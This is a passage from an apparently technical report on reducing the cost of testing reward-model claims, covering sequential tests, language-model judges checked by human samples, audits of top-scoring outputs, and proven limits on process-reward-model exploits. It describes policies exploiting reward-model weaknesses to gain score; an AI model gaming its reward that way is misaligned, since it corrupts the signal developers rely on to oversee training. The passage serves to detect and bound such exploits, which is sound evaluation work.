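Cost is a minor obstacle to these tests for ordinary chat but can be a serious one for specialised work. In the examples above, the four claims take 500 judgements for A, 1,980 for B (two for each pair), 1,040 for C and 860 for a single pair of policies for D, or about 4,400 in total. At $5 each they would cost $22,000, compared with the roughly $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small labelling contract. At $100 each, a plausible price where experts have to check long answers, they would cost $440,000. The tests for B, C and D also have to be repeated as the policy or the reward model changes. Cheaper designs therefore matter most for specialised work.

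#### Sequential tests

A sequential test checks the result after every label and stops once the evidence is strong enough. For claim A, the developer can compare accuracies of 75 and 70 per cent by adding log(0.75/0.70), or 0.069, to a running total for each correct prediction and subtracting 0.182 for each error. The reward model passes if the total reaches 2.77 and fails if it reaches −1.56. These limits give approximately the same error rates as the fixed test of 500 pairs. The sequential test stops after about 310 pairs on average if the true accuracy is 75 per cent and about 210 if it is 70 per cent, although a single test can run past 500.

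Evaluators must set the thresholds before testing begins. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5 per cent significance level after every batch of labels, and stopping at the first pass, would raise the chance of approving a bad reward model above 5 per cent.

#### Automated labels with a human check

A language-model judge can label a very large number of pairs, and people can then label a random sample to correct the result. The developer estimates the reward model's accuracy from the judge's labels and adds the average difference between the two kinds of label in the sample. If the judge and the person disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, equally often in each direction, the difference has a variance of 0.10. The variance of a direct estimate at 75 per cent accuracy is 0.19, so the corrected estimate needs about half as many human labels. If they disagree on 19 per cent of pairs or more, this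 simple correction does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

#### Audits of high-scoring outputs

Optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common, so people can check those outputs for faults that a random sample of all outputs could miss. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a policy's outputs exploit a weakness in the reward model, and all of them are among the top 1 per cent by score. A random sample of 200 outputs has an 18 per cent chance of containing an exploit. In the top 1 per cent, one output in ten is an exploit, so a random sample of 30 of these outputs has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one.

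If people check 300 randomly chosen high-scoring outputs and find no exploit, they can be 95 per cent confident that exploits make up less than 1 per cent of all high-scoring outputs. They cannot infer the reward model's overall accuracy from this sample, or rule out exploits that the policy has not yet discovered. Similarly, the audit in *Jev-as-a-Reward* samples only the last 50 training steps, so it can put an upper bound on the rate of confident misses at the end of training but cannot show whether that rate rose during training.

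Shihab and Afrin advise developers searching a process reward model for exploits to count an edit as an exploit only if it raises the score by more than any numerical or parsing error could. They also distinguish between categories the search has visited, categories where it found an exploit, and categories where the developer has proved a limit on the remaining damage. Only the proven limits support a guarantee. If 90 per cent of categories have a proven limit of 0.02, and exploits in the others can raise the score by at most 0.3, the worst possible rise, averaged over categories, is at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.048. A single exploit could still raise the score by 0.3. The kind of search they ran on real reward models produces evidence of such limits but doesn't prove them.

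These designs reduce the work needed to support claims A, B and C more than claim D, because support for claim D depends on how many finished policies people have judged. A developer with only one policy to assess does not need claim D. If people really prefer the new policy to the old one 60 per cent of the time, about 150 blind comparisons between the two have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new one is better. Checking the scores on a single pair of policies takes 860.
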